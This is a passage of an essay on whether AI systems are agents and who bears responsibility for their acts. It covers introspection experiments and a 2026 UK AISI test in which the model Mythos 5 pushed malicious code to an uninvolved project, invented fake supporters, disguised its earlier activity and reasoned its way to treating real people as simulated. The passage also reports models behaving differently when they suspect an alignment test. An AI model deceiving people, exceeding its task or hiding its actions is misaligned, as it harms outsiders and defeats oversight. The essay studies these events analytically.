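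Others treat AI systems as limited agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can count as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change state without outside prompting and can adapt its own rules. They did not require it to have a mind, and they distinguished being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. The practical case for this view is that it helps people predict what a system will do. Nobody can forecast a large model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights, but someone who knows its goal can often predict that it will try another method when the first fails. But a thermostat also has a goal of sorts, so proponents of this view need to specify how flexibly a system must pursue a goal to count as an agent.

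The last position is that the agent is a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can be an agent if it has procedures for forming judgments and acting on them, even when no member holds every judgment the organization reaches. In 2018, Sven Nyholm applied a similar idea to self-driving cars, describing the car as acting under the supervision of people who set its goals and can stop or change it. This view fits an AI system that does what its company wants, but it is less convincing when the system does something everyone else in the group would have forbidden.

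### Words placed in a model's mouth

People can usually tell a remark they made from one that somebody attributed to them. Software can insert text into a model's side of a conversation, where it looks exactly like text the model produced. In 2025, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested experimentally whether Claude could distinguish inserted text from its own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude typically disowned the word as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at a point before the inserted reply. Claude now accepted the word as intentional.

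The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on what the model had computed before the word appeared, and not only on whether the word suited the conversation. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had the clearest results.

That is some evidence for a simple form of intention, in which a word fits an earlier internal state and the model can check whether it fits. But the model may only be comparing the word with the words it had predicted. By that standard, the novel's opening paragraph in passage (a) would probably count as the model's own, because the model had assigned every word a high probability. The test can therefore help show whether a model produced some words, but not who composed them or whether the model had any reason to produce them.

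Success was also unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey added a concept to the activations and asked Claude whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Models can detect that something has changed without knowing what it is, and then guess a common word such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. It traces the ability to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, rather than to the initial training on text. Detection improved by about 50% when the researchers disabled the internal patterns involved in refusing requests, so a model's ordinary answers about itself may understate what it can detect.

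### The July 2026 incident

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a harder case than an inserted word because the model acted over many steps and affected strangers. AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5.

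In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

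Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Its instructions did not specifically forbid deception either, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part of the network in seven of ten runs with this mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, since some agents took unsanctioned action in runs where the task was solvable as written.

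Anthropic and AISI later replayed the worst run from various points, using simulated responses in place of the real internet. Anthropic's figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI's come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

| Replayed by | Starting point | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
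|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Early | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | Added evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI | Just before it submitted the code | Made 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Continued in all 25 |
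| AISI | Just before it submitted the code | Made the same edits and added an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

AISI edited a summary of the model's earlier work, which software produces so that a long task fits into the model's limited context. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every replay, so they cannot explain why the attack continued.

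They also interrupted the task and asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they let it continue working from the same summary, it still attacked. The questions and the continuations were separate replays, so the model did not give the right answer and then act against it in the same run. The same information led it to the right answer when it was questioned but had no effect on its conduct when it continued the task.

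In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model could recognize the moral reason against the attack but did not act on it. An explicit instruction usually stopped it, and the note about harm also had a large effect early on. That note came earlier than AISI's edit and put a conclusion into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI's edit supplied facts from which the model could draw one. The experiments do not show which difference mattered more. Perhaps Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was harmful but seldom considered the question while pursuing its task. When the tested models continued the attack in replays, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

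### Instructions or dispositions

What a model does depends on both its weights and the text it is given. To separate their effects, researchers can keep the text the same and change the model. Järviniemi and colleagues gave the incident summary to other models, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The instructions alone therefore cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. Something in its weights made the attack more likely, and it is reasonable to call that a disposition.

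A disposition should also appear in other situations. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
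| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low score does not always reflect better values. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack without those obstacles, even though it scored as well as Opus 5.5.

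The newer Anthropic models' scores are also hard to interpret because these models reasoned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. They may have behaved well because they suspected this. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models' suspicion explains their behavior. This problem affects Mythos 5 much less, since it considered the possibility in only 2% of runs, and suspecting a test gives a model a reason to behave better, not worse. GPT-6 Astra's score is uncertain because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

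There is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 had this disposition in cybersecurity challenges, and weaker evidence that its successors lack it. None of this evidence shows how Mythos 5 would behave in other kinds of work.

A disposition alone doesn't make something an agent, since a car can tend to pull left. But the car does so regardless of its surroundings, whereas Mythos 5 changed its methods as circumstances changed. When its permitted attempts failed, it looked for another way in, and when people objected to its code, it invented a supporter. It responded strongly to reasons about how to succeed but, late in the run, almost not at all to facts about who would be harmed.

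The role-play view can explain part of this. After thousands of steps in which a character attacks a software project, the most natural continuation is more of the same, while a line expressing scruples near the beginning creates a different character. This fits both the large effect of the early edit and the tiny effect of the late one. The view explains less well why Opus 5.5, given the same script, dropped the role. If training determines which roles a model will keep playing, and the model plays one in all 25 replays, calling the conduct a role no longer separates it from the model's own dispositions. The attack persisted across replays, unlike the object in the guessing game, which changed whenever the user regenerated the answer.

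The attack is therefore more plausibly an AI system's own act than the accusation in passage (c) is, though no source contained either. Mythos 5 pursued one goal across many steps and changed its methods to reach it, whereas the assistant produced one false sentence that it might not have produced on a second try. "Limited agent" describes Mythos 5 better than "tool" does, as long as the term does not imply that Mythos 5 deserves punishment or that nobody else is responsible.

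### Does imitation excuse?

An excuse has to show that some condition of responsibility was missing, for example because the person had no control or made a reasonable mistake. Where someone learned to do a thing does not show that, so a swindler who learned every trick from a book has no excuse. An AI system's training data includes many accounts of hackers and liars, which could explain where its methods came from. For the same reason, it is not an excuse that the system only imitates that data.

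Imitation would be a stronger excuse if the system could only repeat patterns, whatever the circumstances. The replays are evidence against this, because a note about harm or a direct instruction changed what Mythos 5 usually did. And a system that could only repeat patterns would be no more an agent than a photocopier is, so it would not need an excuse.

Imitation may not be the main explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, regardless of the evidence. Their evidence is indirect because they did not have access to details of the training. If they are right, Mythos 5 learned to cut corners from the way Anthropic trained it rather than from text about people who did.

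A mistake of fact would be a better excuse. Davidson's coffee-spiller thought the cup contained tea, and Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were simulated. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, the company's models had better grounds for such a mistake. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the AISI case, Mythos 5 concluded through its own bad reasoning that the maintainer was simulated.

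Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them too. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes the attack was authorized. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as signs of a fake environment, although the year was 2026.

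Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, but every invalid argument supported the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also stated that conclusion more often as the task went on, without better evidence for it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". In a person, such reasoning usually makes a mistake less excusable, because the person had the evidence and avoided its implications. It is uncertain whether the same applies to Mythos 5. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the reasoning may have caused the attack or may only have justified a strategy already under way. If it only justified the strategy, the supposed mistake does not explain why the attack happened.

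### The responsibility gap

Even if the attack was Mythos 5's own act, the model cannot pay damages or lose a reputation it cares about. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the resulting problem in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for a machine because they know how it works and can control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns its own rules, its makers and operators can no longer predict or control what it does, so it is unfair to blame them. The machine is not a fit target for blame either, so there is nobody who can fairly be blamed.

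The usual reply is that releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide whether to accept technology that nobody can control and, if they do, who is responsible for it. Similarly, someone who brings an unpredictable dog to a playground can be responsible if it bites a child, even without foreseeing which one.

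That reply explains why courts can reasonably hold operators liable, but it makes them responsible for creating the risk rather than for the act itself. The dog's owner was careless but did not bite anyone, and AISI's staff gave an agent too much access but did not deceive the maintainer. Part of Matthias's gap therefore remains, because no person carried out or intended the deception. The philosopher John Danaher has called one version of this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody is a suitable target.

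The remaining gap matters more for satisfying anger than for preventing harm. The maintainer needed someone to stop the agent, remove what it had left behind and change the tests. UK AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the first alert, worked with the software platform GitHub to clean up, and conceded that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It could do all this without deciding whether Mythos 5 was an agent.

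Matthias's argument also weakens as incidents accumulate, because it depends on nobody being able to foresee the behaviour. AISI could say in August 2026 that it had never seen an AI system target real people with social engineering, but an operator who repeated that test unchanged today could not say the same. Operators still cannot predict which stranger a model will target or what it will write, but they know enough about the kind of harm to guard against it.

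### How people share credit and blame

Most output involves no attack, and the practical question is then how much credit or blame the user should get. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect users to earn more blame than praise, because carelessness is enough to earn blame, while praise usually requires skill or effort.

In a 2024 experiment, Brian Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing a helpful or harmful text. The person had used no AI, a standard language model, or a model further trained on their own earlier writing. Participants generally gave users of the personalized model more credit for helpful texts than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful texts, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned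 more blame when the person had used either model than when the person had used no AI.

This pattern partly supports the proposed asymmetry. Credit depended on how much of the user's earlier work had gone into the model, but blame mostly did not. The personalized model's text could be just as far from the user's prompt, so participants were not judging only by that distance.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which a language model wrote personalized text for the participants. They often did not feel that they owned the text, but they tended to leave the AI out when they named an author. They were more likely to credit a ghostwriter they believed was human. Having more influence over the text increased their sense of ownership, but personalizing the model did not. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a byline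 may not show whose act a text was, or even whose act the named person believes it was.

The way people describe a system can also affect who gets the credit. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied reactions to a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), they described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent, while keeping the facts about who had done what the same. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the people who had developed the technology. Public opinion is therefore weak evidence about whether a system is an agent, and a headline such as "AI Showed No Mercy" may shift readers' blame away from whoever was running the test.
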